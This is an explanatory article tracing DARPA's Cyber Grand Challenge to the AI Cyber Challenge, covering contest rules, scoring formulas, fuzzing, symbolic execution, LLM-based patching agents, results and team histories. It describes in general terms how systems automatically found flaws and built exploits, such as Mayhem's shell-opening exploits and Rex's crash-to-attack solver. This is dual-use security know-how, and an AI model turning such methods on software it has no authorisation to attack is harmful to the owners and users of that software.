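# From DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge to the AI Cyber Challenge

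## The two challenges, and the move from compiled programs to open-source code

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were prize contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the first from 2014 to 2016 and the second from 2023 to 2025. In its prize contests, DARPA sets a task that nobody can yet do well, opens it to outside teams and pays those whose machines perform best. The best-known example is the driverless-car race of the 2000s. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the CGC as an attempt to do for computer security what that race had done for vehicles. David Brumley led the company that won the CGC.

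Each team builds a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might reserve space for 64 characters but never check whether a user has sent 500. The standard automatic way to find such mistakes is fuzzing, which means running the program on a very large number of generated inputs and seeing which ones make it crash. An input that demonstrates a flaw, such as by crashing the program every time, is called a proof of vulnerability. These proofs suit a contest because a computer can replay them to confirm that the flaw is real, without a human judge.

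### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the CGC, according to *CGC*, DARPA's page on the program. In a qualifying event on 3 June 2015, their systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, and the best seven advanced to the final. The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON, on a network with no outside connection. The event log in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* covers 96 rounds and 82 programs over about nine hours and 13 minutes, although DARPA's own pages give lengths from "more than eight hours" to "nearly twelve".

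Mayhem, the system from Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Xandra, from the team TECHx, won $1 million for second place. Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara hacking team Shellphish, won $750,000 for third, though DARPA (2016) confirmed its place only on 7 August, after further checks. Mayhem then played against human teams in DEF CON's own contest and came last of 15, much as DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, had predicted.

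The final was a version of capture the flag, a game in which hacking teams defend their own copies of a set of programs and attack everyone else's. The machines received binaries, which are programs in machine code, without the human-readable source. A CRS could send the referee a rewritten binary with the flaw repaired, an attack on a particular rival, or rules for filtering its own network traffic. To count, an attack had to either crash the rival's program with prearranged values in the processor's registers, as a stand-in for taking control of the machine, or read four bytes from a designated page of memory, as a stand-in for stealing a secret. Patching a program took it offline for a round, during which every rival could download the patch and look for holes in it.

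DARPA built a stripped-down operating system for the contest, DECREE, and had outside authors write new programs for it. Programs use system calls to request things from an operating system, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has hundreds of these calls, but DECREE had only seven. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) lists them: stop, send, receive, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and fetch random numbers. DECREE had no threads, signals, shared memory or files.

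That made the problem tractable. Every system call is a point where the outside world can change what a program does next, so an analysis tool needs a model of each one, and seven are few enough to model completely. DECREE programs were also repeatable. According to LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016), a guide by the group that then ran the DEF CON contest, the same starting conditions and input always produced the same instructions and memory accesses. A machine that had found a crash could therefore reproduce it. Many in Shellphish thought DECREE was "the biggest thing that made the CGC possible".

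The programs were substantial. *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), a post by the New York security company Trail of Bits, mentions games, content management systems and image processors. Because the programmers had written everything from scratch, they could also give the referee a proof for every planted flaw and thousands of tests to show whether a patch had broken anything. Trail of Bits preferred this to open-source projects with added bugs, where nobody can be sure of knowing all the flaws. But the company also complained that "the real world doesn't run on DECREE", and its staff rewrote the programs to run on ordinary computers.

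### Scoring a round in 2016

The scoring rule was a product. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed it, give three factors for each program in each round, and the contest multiplied the result by 100:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability, which ran from 0 to 1, was the lower of two scores, one for how many functionality tests the program still passed and one for how much time, memory and file size the defenses added, with a small allowance before any penalty. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the CRS broke into. For example, a CRS earned 100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1.33, or about 253 points, if its patched program scored 0.95 for availability, no rival broke in, and it broke into two of its six rivals. The maximum was 400, as Lunge Technology's *Scores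 as of this round*, part of the contest archive, confirms.

Under the rule, a machine that did nothing kept full availability and an evaluation of 1, so it collected 200 points for each program that nobody broke and 100 for each that somebody did. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) added this up from the published data and got 258,500 points for the entire final. Mayhem had 270,042, Xandra 262,036 and Mechanical Phish 254,452, so an idle machine would have come third and won $750,000. The estimate is probably slightly too high, since some attacks that failed against patched rivals would have worked on an unpatched program.

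Price and colleagues report that the finalists proved only 20 of the 82 programs vulnerable, so teams had little reason to patch when doing so usually meant a round offline for no benefit. They suggest that running the program authors' own attacks against every machine might have given teams a better reason to defend.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The new element was the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code that can read and write both. DARPA (2023) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners that would lend technology and expertise, with the Open Source Security Foundation as an adviser on the challenges. The competition targeted open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain this software, and DARPA cited a Linux Foundation estimate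 that it forms part of roughly 80 percent of modern software stacks. DARPA did not mention the CGC in the announcement.

In March 2024 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined the AI Cyber Challenge. According to DARPA (2024), ARPA-H contributed an additional $20 million to reward top performers and help move the resulting tools into hospital systems and medical devices. That August, 42 teams competed in the semifinal at DEF CON. Seven advanced and received $2 million each, as reported in Vumetric's *DARPA, ARPA-H award $14m to 7 AIxCC semifinalists, with a catch* (2024); the original plan allowed at most five finalists. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* gives the total prize money as $29.5 million. This equals the $14 million for the semifinal, the $8.5 million for the final and the $1 million that DARPA had planned to give each of seven small businesses to fund their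 entry.

DARPA announced the AIxCC winners in August 2025, but the final's scored round began earlier. The agency had scheduled it to open on 26 June, and Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, reported on its blog on 2 July that it was in progress (*Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!*, 2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues give the fullest account of the round in *SoK* (2026). They had the organizers' complete database, and several of them worked at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team. They call AIxCC a "spiritual successor" to the CGC.

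By their count, the seven systems ran for 142.7 hours on 53 challenges in C and Java, 48 of which counted toward the score. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLM use during the round. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every finalist another $50,000 in credits for development before the round, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

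Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, came first with 392.8 points and won $4 million. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points and won $3 million. Theori, a company with staff in the US and South Korea, came third with 210.7 points and won $1.5 million. Fuzzing Brain (153.7), Shellphish (135.9), 42-b3yond-6ug (105.0) and Lacrosse (9.6) followed.

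### The two tasks side by side

| | CGC final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine receives | Binaries for DECREE, with no source code | Source code of real C and Java projects, most with planted flaws, plus tools to build and test them |
| What it submits | Rewritten binaries, attacks, network filters | Crashing inputs, source-code patches, verdicts on flaw reports, bundles that link these |
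| Does it attack rivals? | Yes, up to six at a time | No |
| Does it see rivals' patches? | Yes | No |
| What earns points | Keeping programs running and intruders out, breaking into rivals | Correct submissions, with more for early ones and a penalty for wrong ones |
| Do slow patches cost points? | Yes | No |
| Outside connections | None | Approved LLMs, the contest server, and whatever a project needs in order to build |

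DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes the later task. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into some part of the project. A proof of vulnerability was a string of bytes that crashed the project when passed through a harness. The organizers took this set-up from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the CRS had to find flaws that a single proposed change had introduced or exposed, as a maintainer must when a contributor submits a change. A patch was a list of edits to the source code, in the format programmers already use.

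It is tempting to describe this as the same task made harder, and I don't think the rules bear that out.

In some respects, the 2025 task was easier. The systems could read the source code, nobody was attacking them, and a plain crash counted as proof, whereas the CGC had required a controlled one. But the software was larger. The 2025 projects ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million, for the network analyzer Wireshark, and had the build scripts and odd dependencies of real projects. Price and colleagues say that many CGC programs were so small that the organizers padded them with spare data.

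The referee also judged patches differently in the two challenges. In 2016 a patch that slowed a program by much more than 5 percent lost points. In 2025 DARPA considered speed only for unscored recognition, although Trail of Bits had asked for it to count toward the score. The 2025 referee also tested each patch against proofs from every team and from the organizers. Price and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2018, but Zhang and colleagues trace the change to a problem in the AIxCC semifinal, where a CRS could not score for a patch unless it had found its own proof.

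### Scoring the 2025 final

For each challenge the referee added up the points for four kinds of submission and multiplied the sum by an accuracy factor. Most points shrank with time. DARPA defines a time multiplier, τ, that falls in a straight line from 1 when the challenge opens to 0.5 at the deadline:

- A proof of vulnerability earns 2τ, so between 1 and 2 points.
- A patch earns 6τ, so between 3 and 6.
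- A correct verdict on a flaw report earns τ, so between 0.5 and 1. The organizers sent out reports in the format that code-scanning tools use, and some of them were false. Here the clock starts when the report goes out.
- A bundle, which states that certain submissions concern the same flaw, earns half the value of the proof and patch in it, plus up to 3 points for tying them to a report. The most it can earn is 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7.

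A wrong bundle loses points. Zhang and colleagues give the range of bundle scores as −7 to +7, but under the wording of DARPA's guide, the bonus for the report drops to zero when any pairing is wrong, so the largest loss would be 4 points.

The accuracy factor is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Zhang and colleagues report a 6 percent loss at 50 percent accuracy and a 13 percent loss at 40 percent, which matches the formula (0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and 0.6⁴ = 0.1296). At 90 percent accuracy, the loss is 0.01 percent.

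Suppose a challenge lasts 24 hours. After 6 hours, when τ is 0.875, a CRS submits a working proof and earns 1.75 points. After 12 hours, when τ is 0.75, it submits a successful patch and earns 4.5. It bundles the two correctly and gains half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375 points. If the CRS also sent three patches that fixed nothing, only three of its six submissions would be accurate, and the score would drop to 9.375 × 0.9375, or 8.79. With nine useless patches, r would be 0.25 and the score 6.41. A bad bundle can lower the score even more. If the CRS had sent no useless patches but had bundled its proof with a patch for a different flaw, it would have lost the 3.125 points instead of gaining them and ended with about 3.09.

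This factor decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million less. 31.7 percent of Theori's patches were accurate, compared with 79.2 percent for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's errors came in bursts on a few challenges. Because the factor applies to each challenge separately, Theori still kept about 93 percent of its points.

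### Could the models have memorized the answers?

The CGC's programs were new, so no machine could have encountered them before. With real projects, an LLM's training data may include descriptions of their old flaws. The draft rules that DARPA released for comment in December 2023 made this a practical concern, because the sample challenge used a Linux kernel flaw that had become public in 2021 and was put back into the code.

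Trail of Bits, which later finished second, objected to the competition's format in January 2024 and summarized its case in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format*. It argued that commercial models had almost certainly trained on published flaws, especially those that blog posts explain in detail. A CRS built on such a model would have an unfair advantage over other approaches, and because LLMs do much worse on new problems, a high score would be weak evidence of performance outside the contest. Trail of Bits asked DARPA to exclude flaws that became public before the models' training ended, and to draw at least 65 percent of the challenges from projects whose names stayed secret until each stage began, so that teams could not tune their systems to them.

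The final more or less met both requests. The organizers wrote most of its 63 planned flaws by hand and inserted these synthetic vulnerabilities into copies of the real projects. The few others were real flaws discovered while the organizers were preparing the challenges. Zhang and colleagues say the organizers chose these flaws to avoid training contamination. DARPA also kept every project secret until the round began, not just 65 percent of them. It is unclear whether Trail of Bits' letter brought this about. The change log in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) attributes a March 2024 revision to public feedback, without naming anyone.

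Synthetic flaws are a good but incomplete answer. The organizers modeled them on historical flaws, so a model that had learned the old pattern could still benefit from it, as a human expert would. The projects, such as Wireshark and the download tool curl, have also been public for decades, so anyone could compare a clean copy with the contest version and see what the organizers had changed. DARPA banned that comparison, along with any attempt to recognize the organizers' coding style, and made disqualification the penalty.

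## From symbolic execution to large language models

### Solving for an input instead of guessing it

A program might read a 32-bit number x and crash only if 3x + 7 = 1000. A fuzzer that guesses at random has a 1 in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of triggering the crash on each try. At 1,000 runs a second, trying every value would take about 50 days. Symbolic execution instead treats x as an unknown. The tool steps through the program and tracks what each instruction does to x, so when it reaches the test, it has the expression 3x + 7. It then passes the equation to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, and the solver immediately returns x = 331.

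Symbolic execution struggles with real programs because they contain many tests. When a test's outcome depends on the input, the tool has to follow both branches, each with its own growing list of conditions. Thirty independent yes-or-no tests in a row give 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. A loop that checks each character of a 64-character input for a space gives 2⁶⁴. Researchers call this path explosion. Some operations, such as cryptographic hashes, also produce conditions that solvers can't handle in a reasonable time.

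Fuzzers have the opposite weakness. Most of them keep any input that reaches new code and then make small changes to it, which gets them through ordinary code with little computation. But a basic fuzzer can't detect a near miss, so on the test above it treats x = 330 the same as x = 5. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between fuzzing, which scales but may leave paths unexplored, and symbolic execution, which is precise but doesn't scale. Because the two methods get stuck in different places, the leading systems of 2016 ran them together.

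### Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, from binary to patch

Mayhem began by translating each binary into an intermediate representation, a simpler language that makes every effect of a machine instruction explicit. It then ran a fuzzer and a symbolic executor side by side. It also searched around each crash for further flaws, on the theory that a program with one mistake probably has another nearby.

Brumley writes that the team first looked for the single best technique and later came to see this as a mistake. By the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent. The figures count each bug under the tool that triggered it, but the symbolic executor had often reached a promising piece of code first and passed it to the fuzzer, so 33 percent probably understates the contribution of symbolic execution.

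To repair a program, Mayhem first generated regression tests that recorded how the original binary behaved. It then created some patches that hardened the whole program against common attacks, whether or not it had found a flaw, and others that added a safety check at the site of a particular bug. Mayhem replayed the tests on each patched version, measured the slowdown, and chose which version to deploy.

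These methods also worked outside DECREE. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem recorded 2.6 million crashes, traced them to 13,875 distinct bugs, and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, or about one for every 55 bugs.

Mechanical Phish used a component called Driller to pass work between its fuzzer and solver. The fuzzer ran until it stopped reaching new code. Driller then replayed the inputs that the fuzzer had kept and recorded the conditions along each path. Where those inputs had all gone the same way at a branch, Driller used the solver to find an input that would go the other way, and passed it back to the fuzzer. In the example above, the fuzzer would supply some x that fails the test and Driller would return 331. Because Driller stayed close to paths that the fuzzer had already taken, it avoided most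 of the path explosion.

Another component, Rex, turned crashes into attacks. It worked out which registers and memory the input controlled, then solved for an input that would put the contest's required values there. For defense, Patcherex rewrote the binary to add general protections, such as encrypting the return addresses that an attacker might overwrite. These protections didn't require understanding the particular flaw.

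### Inside a 2025 system

Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven AIxCC finalists. The systems differ a lot, but most of them follow a similar sequence.

Fuzzers start immediately on many processors in parallel, while an LLM reads the harness and the surrounding source code to work out what a valid input looks like. If the faulty code handles data that the program has just decompressed, a fuzzer that changes random bytes in a compressed file will mostly produce files that fail to decompress. The LLM can instead write a short Python script that builds the data, compresses it properly and saves the result. All six teams that generated inputs with LLMs had the model write scripts instead of the inputs themselves, probably because a script gets lengths, checksums and compression exactly right, while an LLM writing raw bytes often doesn't.

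Five teams also built agents, LLMs that can use tools and choose their next step from the results, to target particular flaws. Typically, one agent uses LLM analysis and conventional code scanners to list suspicious places in the code, and drops the unlikely ones. Another tries to write an input that triggers the flaw, using a debugger and records of which code each attempt reached. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this second job between two agents, with one getting the program to the suspicious line and the other finding the value that would make it fail. All five teams passed results from these attempts to the fuzzers, since an input that almost works may need only a small random change.

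Once the CRS has a crash, an LLM receives the crash report, searches the code for the cause and writes a patch. The CRS builds the patched project, replays the crashing input and, in six of the seven systems, runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the LLM usually gets the error message and tries again. Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain also briefly fuzz the patched program to catch fixes that block one crashing input but not similar ones.

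### Three ways to divide the work

Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined every method that the team could get to work. It consisted of separate systems for C, for Java and for both languages, plus others for patches and flaw reports. The C system heavily changed how a project was built and used LLMs sparingly, while the multi-language system left the build unchanged and relied on LLMs much more. The team chose opposing designs so that a fault in one would not bring down the rest. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the multi-language system received 37.1 percent of the LLM budget and patching 24.8 percent. Atlantis had eight patching agents and stopped once any of them produced a patch that passed its checks.

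Atlantis also gave LLMs different degrees of trust. Some agents explored the code freely. Elsewhere, the LLM only guessed at details such as an input format, which Atlantis treated as hints. A bad hint wasted time but couldn't create a false result.

Trail of Bits used LLMs more sparingly in its system, Buttercup. It broke the job into fixed steps and used LLMs only where older tools fell short. It also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed that a cheaper model would do if the steps were small enough. For patches, one agent diagnosed the cause, another planned the fix, a third wrote it and a fourth analyzed failures. Team Atlanta similarly found that the small GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger models on its tasks.

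Theori's RoboDuck relied mainly on agents. It was built around a list of suspected flaws that LLMs proposed, filtered, tried to trigger and tried to fix. To filter the list cheaply, RoboDuck used the probabilities the LLM assigned to its possible answers as a measure of confidence. It would submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and checking how its other patches had fared. Team Atlanta counts three correct patches that Theori obtained this way. Atlantis could have done the same, but Team Atlanta decided after much debate that the risk to accuracy was too high.

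### Fuzzers stayed and solvers mostly went

All seven finalists ran fuzzers in parallel, and 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse used little else to find flaws. LLMs mostly supplemented fuzzing rather than replacing it.

Symbolic execution fared worse. Only Team Atlanta kept a form of it, called concolic execution, which runs the program on an actual input and collects the conditions along the path it takes, much as Driller did. The team had hoped to use existing tools but found that even the best weren't ready for large real-world projects, so it adapted one for C and wrote its own for Java. Zhang and colleagues list no such component in Shellphish's 2025 system, even though Shellphish had built Driller.

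In four of the 2025 systems, when the fuzzer stalled at a branch, an LLM read the code there and wrote an input to get past it. Driller had used a solver to do the same job with equations. LLMs can handle obstacles that would overwhelm a solver, such as regular expressions, Unicode conversion and compressed data, but exact calculation is harder for them. No finalist found either of two flaws in curl that lay behind several steps of encryption or bit manipulation.

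### How much did the language models add?

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the final's 63 planned flaws. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. The Java programs often required highly structured input, and many of their flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

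The test favored fuzzing because the researchers fuzzed only harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, while the contest systems had to spread their effort over about 300 harnesses. The C result also depends on three projects, Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks, which contain 21 of the 40 flaws. According to their notes, the organizers designed these flaws mainly to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart, not to be hard to find.

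Fuzzing missed 29 flaws. Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 of them, and together they found 22, of which 8 were in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the CRS had to examine one proposed change to the code, so the LLMs helped most when the task narrowed down where to look.

Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs with most of this gain. Their evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had little beyond basic fuzzing and LLMs, yet each found several of the 22. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug had also built directed fuzzers, which steer toward chosen lines of code, but these found nothing unique in the challenges about code changes.

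A proper test would be an ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time and run the system again. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost of the LLM calls and the work of moving seven very different systems onto one platform.

They also had a stake in the answer. The authors include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organized the competition. They tested with the fuzzer from Atlantis, and a gift from Team Atlanta paid for part of the work. Still, one of their main conclusions is unflattering to the competitors: plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent, if run reliably, would have been enough for a place in the top three.

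### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

For patching, the same researchers tested two standalone agents. MultiRetrieval is a simple search-and-patch agent taken from Atlantis, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organizers' challenges existed. For each of the 63 flaws, each agent received the crashing input and crash report, and could produce up to three patches in each of three runs. Two experts then reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks.

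MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33. But 26 of the 57 MultiRetrieval patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong (46 percent), as were 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 percent). One patch, meant to stop a malicious archive from writing outside its folder, converted every relative link in the archive to an absolute one. It stopped the crash and passed the tests, but users extracting an archive would have received broken links.

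The more accurate finalists did better. Team Atlanta got 16 percent of its submitted patches wrong, and Trail of Bits got 21 percent wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to extra checks, such as testing a patch against several crashing inputs or having an LLM review it.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the standalone agents attempted all 63 flaws, including the hardest, while the finalists mostly patched flaws they had managed to trigger. Shellphish had no wrong patches, and the researchers suspect this is partly because of which flaws it patched.

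### Have general coding agents overtaken these systems?

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier patching test on the same 63 flaws, using ten combinations of newer models and off-the-shelf coding agents. The best combination fixed about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. The model mattered more than the agent software. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

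*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the main designs the finalists used and tested them on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. Claude Code fixed 16 and the best specialized design fixed 13, but Claude Code used many more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). These counts rest on automatic checks, so some of the fixes may be wrong.

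*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between the top three AIxCC systems, running on current models, and general coding agents. It moved past flaws in C and C++ projects into newer versions of the code and altered the surrounding code so that a model couldn't simply recall the original fix. OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 59 percent of the 213 tasks and Claude Code solved 57 percent. Among the AIxCC systems, Atlantis solved 48 percent, Buttercup 43 percent and RoboDuck 30 percent. Atlantis had a budget of $20 per task, while the other four had $5. Codex, Buttercup and RoboDuck all used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

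Shen and colleagues trace much of this gap to restrictions that were once useful. For instance, one Atlantis agent may change only one function per patch, which kept weaker models on task but now stops stronger ones from making the right fix. Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5 percent of tasks because its search tool couldn't find the relevant code. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these 2025 programs than against specialized systems in general.

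Newer models still produce convincing but wrong patches. In Team Atlanta's test, even the best combination got about 20 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks wrong. In *PatchBench*, the three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97 percent of tasks, but their success rate fell below 60 percent when Shen and colleagues also tried related crashing inputs and checked that the program still behaved properly on harmless ones.

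The evidence still favors a specialized design for finding flaws. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, rebuilt the fourth-placed system and tested it on the final's 40 flaws in C. It found 36, including the two in curl that every finalist had missed. Claude Code found 26 with the same top model and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. Team Atlanta had found 29 during the contest, but comparing that with the later results is unfair because Sheng and colleagues told both the rebuilt system and Claude Code which harness to use and ran them on newer models. They were also testing their own system on challenges they already knew.

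In their ablation, they removed the component that aims LLM-guided fuzzing at one suspected flaw at a time, and the system found only 19 of the 40 and none of the 12 they had classed as hard. When they instead removed general background fuzzing, it still found 35 but took about twice as long on challenges about code changes.

One of the hard flaws illustrates what the guided search adds. A program kept a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59, and failed if a timestamp had a seconds value of 60, which occurs only when timekeepers add a leap second. An earlier check rejected most such timestamps. The agent worked this out and tried past leap seconds until one passed the check.

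Combining methods is also still useful. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean the tools and context around a model, compares 24 configurations on a company's private code. No single configuration found every flaw that the 24 found together. Team Atlanta found that having an LLM choose among patches from several agents worked at least as well as using the best single agent.

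Symbolic execution now has a smaller role. Bajaj and colleagues, two of whom helped write Driller, used agents to look for flaws in Windows drivers, but most of the flaws the agents proposed were not real. The researchers therefore had the agents write scripts for angr, the analysis toolkit Driller was built on, to test whether any input could trigger the suspected flaw. The scripts followed at most three layers of function calls, to limit path explosion. They ruled out many false reports, such as those where the agent had overlooked a size check in another function, but a person still had to review the rest.

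## Teams, people and programs that link the two contests

Four of the seven AIxCC finalists had some connection to the autonomous hacking systems of the CGC era, as did one team that missed the final. Most of these connections are through people, and there is clear evidence of software passing from one contest to the other in only one case.

| Team | In the CGC | In AIxCC | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
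| GrammaTech | Xandra, with the University of Virginia | VERSATIL, not a finalist | Software and the partnership |
| Trail of Bits | Cyberdyne | Buttercup | The company and a design principle |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | Artiphishell | The team and some of its people |
| Theori | No entry, but some staff had worked on Mayhem | RoboDuck | People |
| SIFT | Unclear | Lacrosse | People and earlier research on fuzzing |
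| Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain, 42-b3yond-6ug | No known link | Atlantis, FuzzingBrain, BugBuster | Nothing known |

### Xandra's software returns

Team TECHx, which came second in 2016, was a partnership between the University of Virginia and GrammaTech, a security company that does much of its research for the government. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, the team's system, Xandra, combined AFL, a fuzzer from Michal Zalewski of Google, with GrammaTech's symbolic executor, Grace. GrammaTech rated Xandra's attacks as average overall but very fast, which gave each one more time to earn points.

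After the contest, GrammaTech turned this technology into Proteus, a commercial platform that tests and repairs binaries. For AIxCC, the company again teamed up with the University of Virginia, added Carnegie Mellon University, and won one of the $1 million small-business awards. Flores Montoya writes in *Our Contender for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that GrammaTech built the new system, VERSATIL, on Proteus, which "owes its existence" to the CGC.

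Much of VERSATIL still had to be new, and GrammaTech planned to add source-code patching, automatic harness writing and LLMs. An LLM would pick out suspicious code, static analysis would narrow the list, and a fuzzer would target what remained. VERSATIL did not reach the final, so the one documented transfer of software between the contests had no effect on the 2025 results.

### Trail of Bits keeps the architecture

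Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system, Cyberdyne, found bugs in 65 of the 131 programs in the CGC's 2015 qualifying event, the second-highest total, and patched 94. Cyberdyne still finished ninth, two places short of the final.

Trail of Bits' system, Cyberdyne, scored poorly in the Cyber Grand Challenge because its patches slowed programs down. It translated each binary into an intermediate language, added checks on memory use, and translated the result back into machine code. DARPA found that the typical patched program used 76 percent more processor time. In its own tests, the company had measured only 33 percent for its slowest method. Memory had looked like the larger problem, so its engineers had reduced memory use even though this made programs slower. They estimated their score at 106, enough for second place, but the official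 score was 21.36. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret. Teams could try out their systems in two earlier scored events, but Trail of Bits did not have its patcher fully working until after the second. This experience may be why the company later asked DARPA to count patch speed in the AIxCC score.

Cyberdyne reached the 2016 final anyway, because the rules allowed teams to merge after qualifying. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, write that an improved version became a key part of Deep Red's bug-finding. Deep Red was one of the seven finalists.

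In the same month as the final, Trail of Bits used Cyberdyne to audit zlib, a widely used compression library, for a Mozilla fund. Goodman and Dinaburg believe this was the first paid automated security audit. They adapted zlib to DECREE rather than adapting Cyberdyne to Linux, and wrote stand-ins for the system functions that DECREE lacked. As they had expected with such a heavily inspected library, Cyberdyne found no memory errors.

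The audit still needed people to get zlib to build for DECREE and to write harnesses, which the company called drivers. Cyberdyne never ran one of zlib's source files because no driver used it. In the AIxCC final, the organizers did both jobs for the teams, but there is little reason to credit Cyberdyne for this, since the set-up came from OSS-Fuzz.

When Trail of Bits announced its own small-business award in March 2024, it said it intended to adapt Cyberdyne's use of many independent machines for AIxCC. Each Cyberdyne machine could do both fuzzing and symbolic execution, so a hard problem or a crash on one did not hold up the others. For AIxCC, the company wanted the machines to specialize in different kinds of challenge, because the new contest would involve several programming languages.

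In 2024, Trail of Bits also planned to keep LLMs away from finding vulnerabilities in source code and use narrower AI models instead, because it had tested LLMs for the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce and rated them as novices at that task. But by the final, according to Zhang and colleagues, Buttercup had an LLM agent that judged for itself where a flaw might be while trying to write an input to trigger it.

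The people had largely changed too. Neither Goodman nor Dinaburg appears on the Buttercup roster that Trail of Bits presented at DEF CON. Michael Brown, the team's leader, says in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that he had worked on AI for security for about seven years, so he began that work after the CGC. None of these accounts mentions any Cyberdyne code in Buttercup.

### Shellphish keeps the team

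Shellphish began at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2005 as a team for DEF CON's hacking contest. It now also has members from Arizona State and Purdue universities, and its AIxCC team had more than 30 members, according to DARPA (2025). Yan Shoshitaishvili and Giovanni Vigna, who both co-wrote Driller, were involved in the AIxCC effort. Vigna advised the team, and Shoshitaishvili was one of two members who discussed Artiphishell with Zhang and colleagues.

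The 2016 tools are harder to find in the new system, Artiphishell. Two of Mechanical Phish's main components were Rex, which handled controlled crashes, and Patcherex, which handled machine-code patches. AIxCC required neither function. Zhang and colleagues describe Artiphishell as 53 components that a purpose-built platform started as needed. One component used LLMs to add notes to the source code that guided the fuzzer toward internal states worth exploring, an approach no other finalist tried.

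Artiphishell used AFL++, a successor to AFL, the fuzzer in Mechanical Phish. But AFL came from outside Shellphish and was widely used in the field. GrammaTech counted at least three other CGC teams that used it, so this link is hardly specific to Shellphish.

The ACTION AI Institute, a research center directed by Vigna and funded by the US National Science Foundation, attributes Artiphishell to its own work on security agents and does not mention Mechanical Phish. This is weak evidence that Artiphishell departed from the earlier system, because an institute announcing a success has a reason to credit itself. The safest conclusion is that Shellphish brought experienced people to a largely new system.

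### From Mayhem to Theori

Tyler Nighswander worked as a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon, where Mayhem originated, before joining the ForAllSecure team for the CGC. In ForAllSecure's podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, he estimates that the contest took about 80 percent of the team's time for two years.

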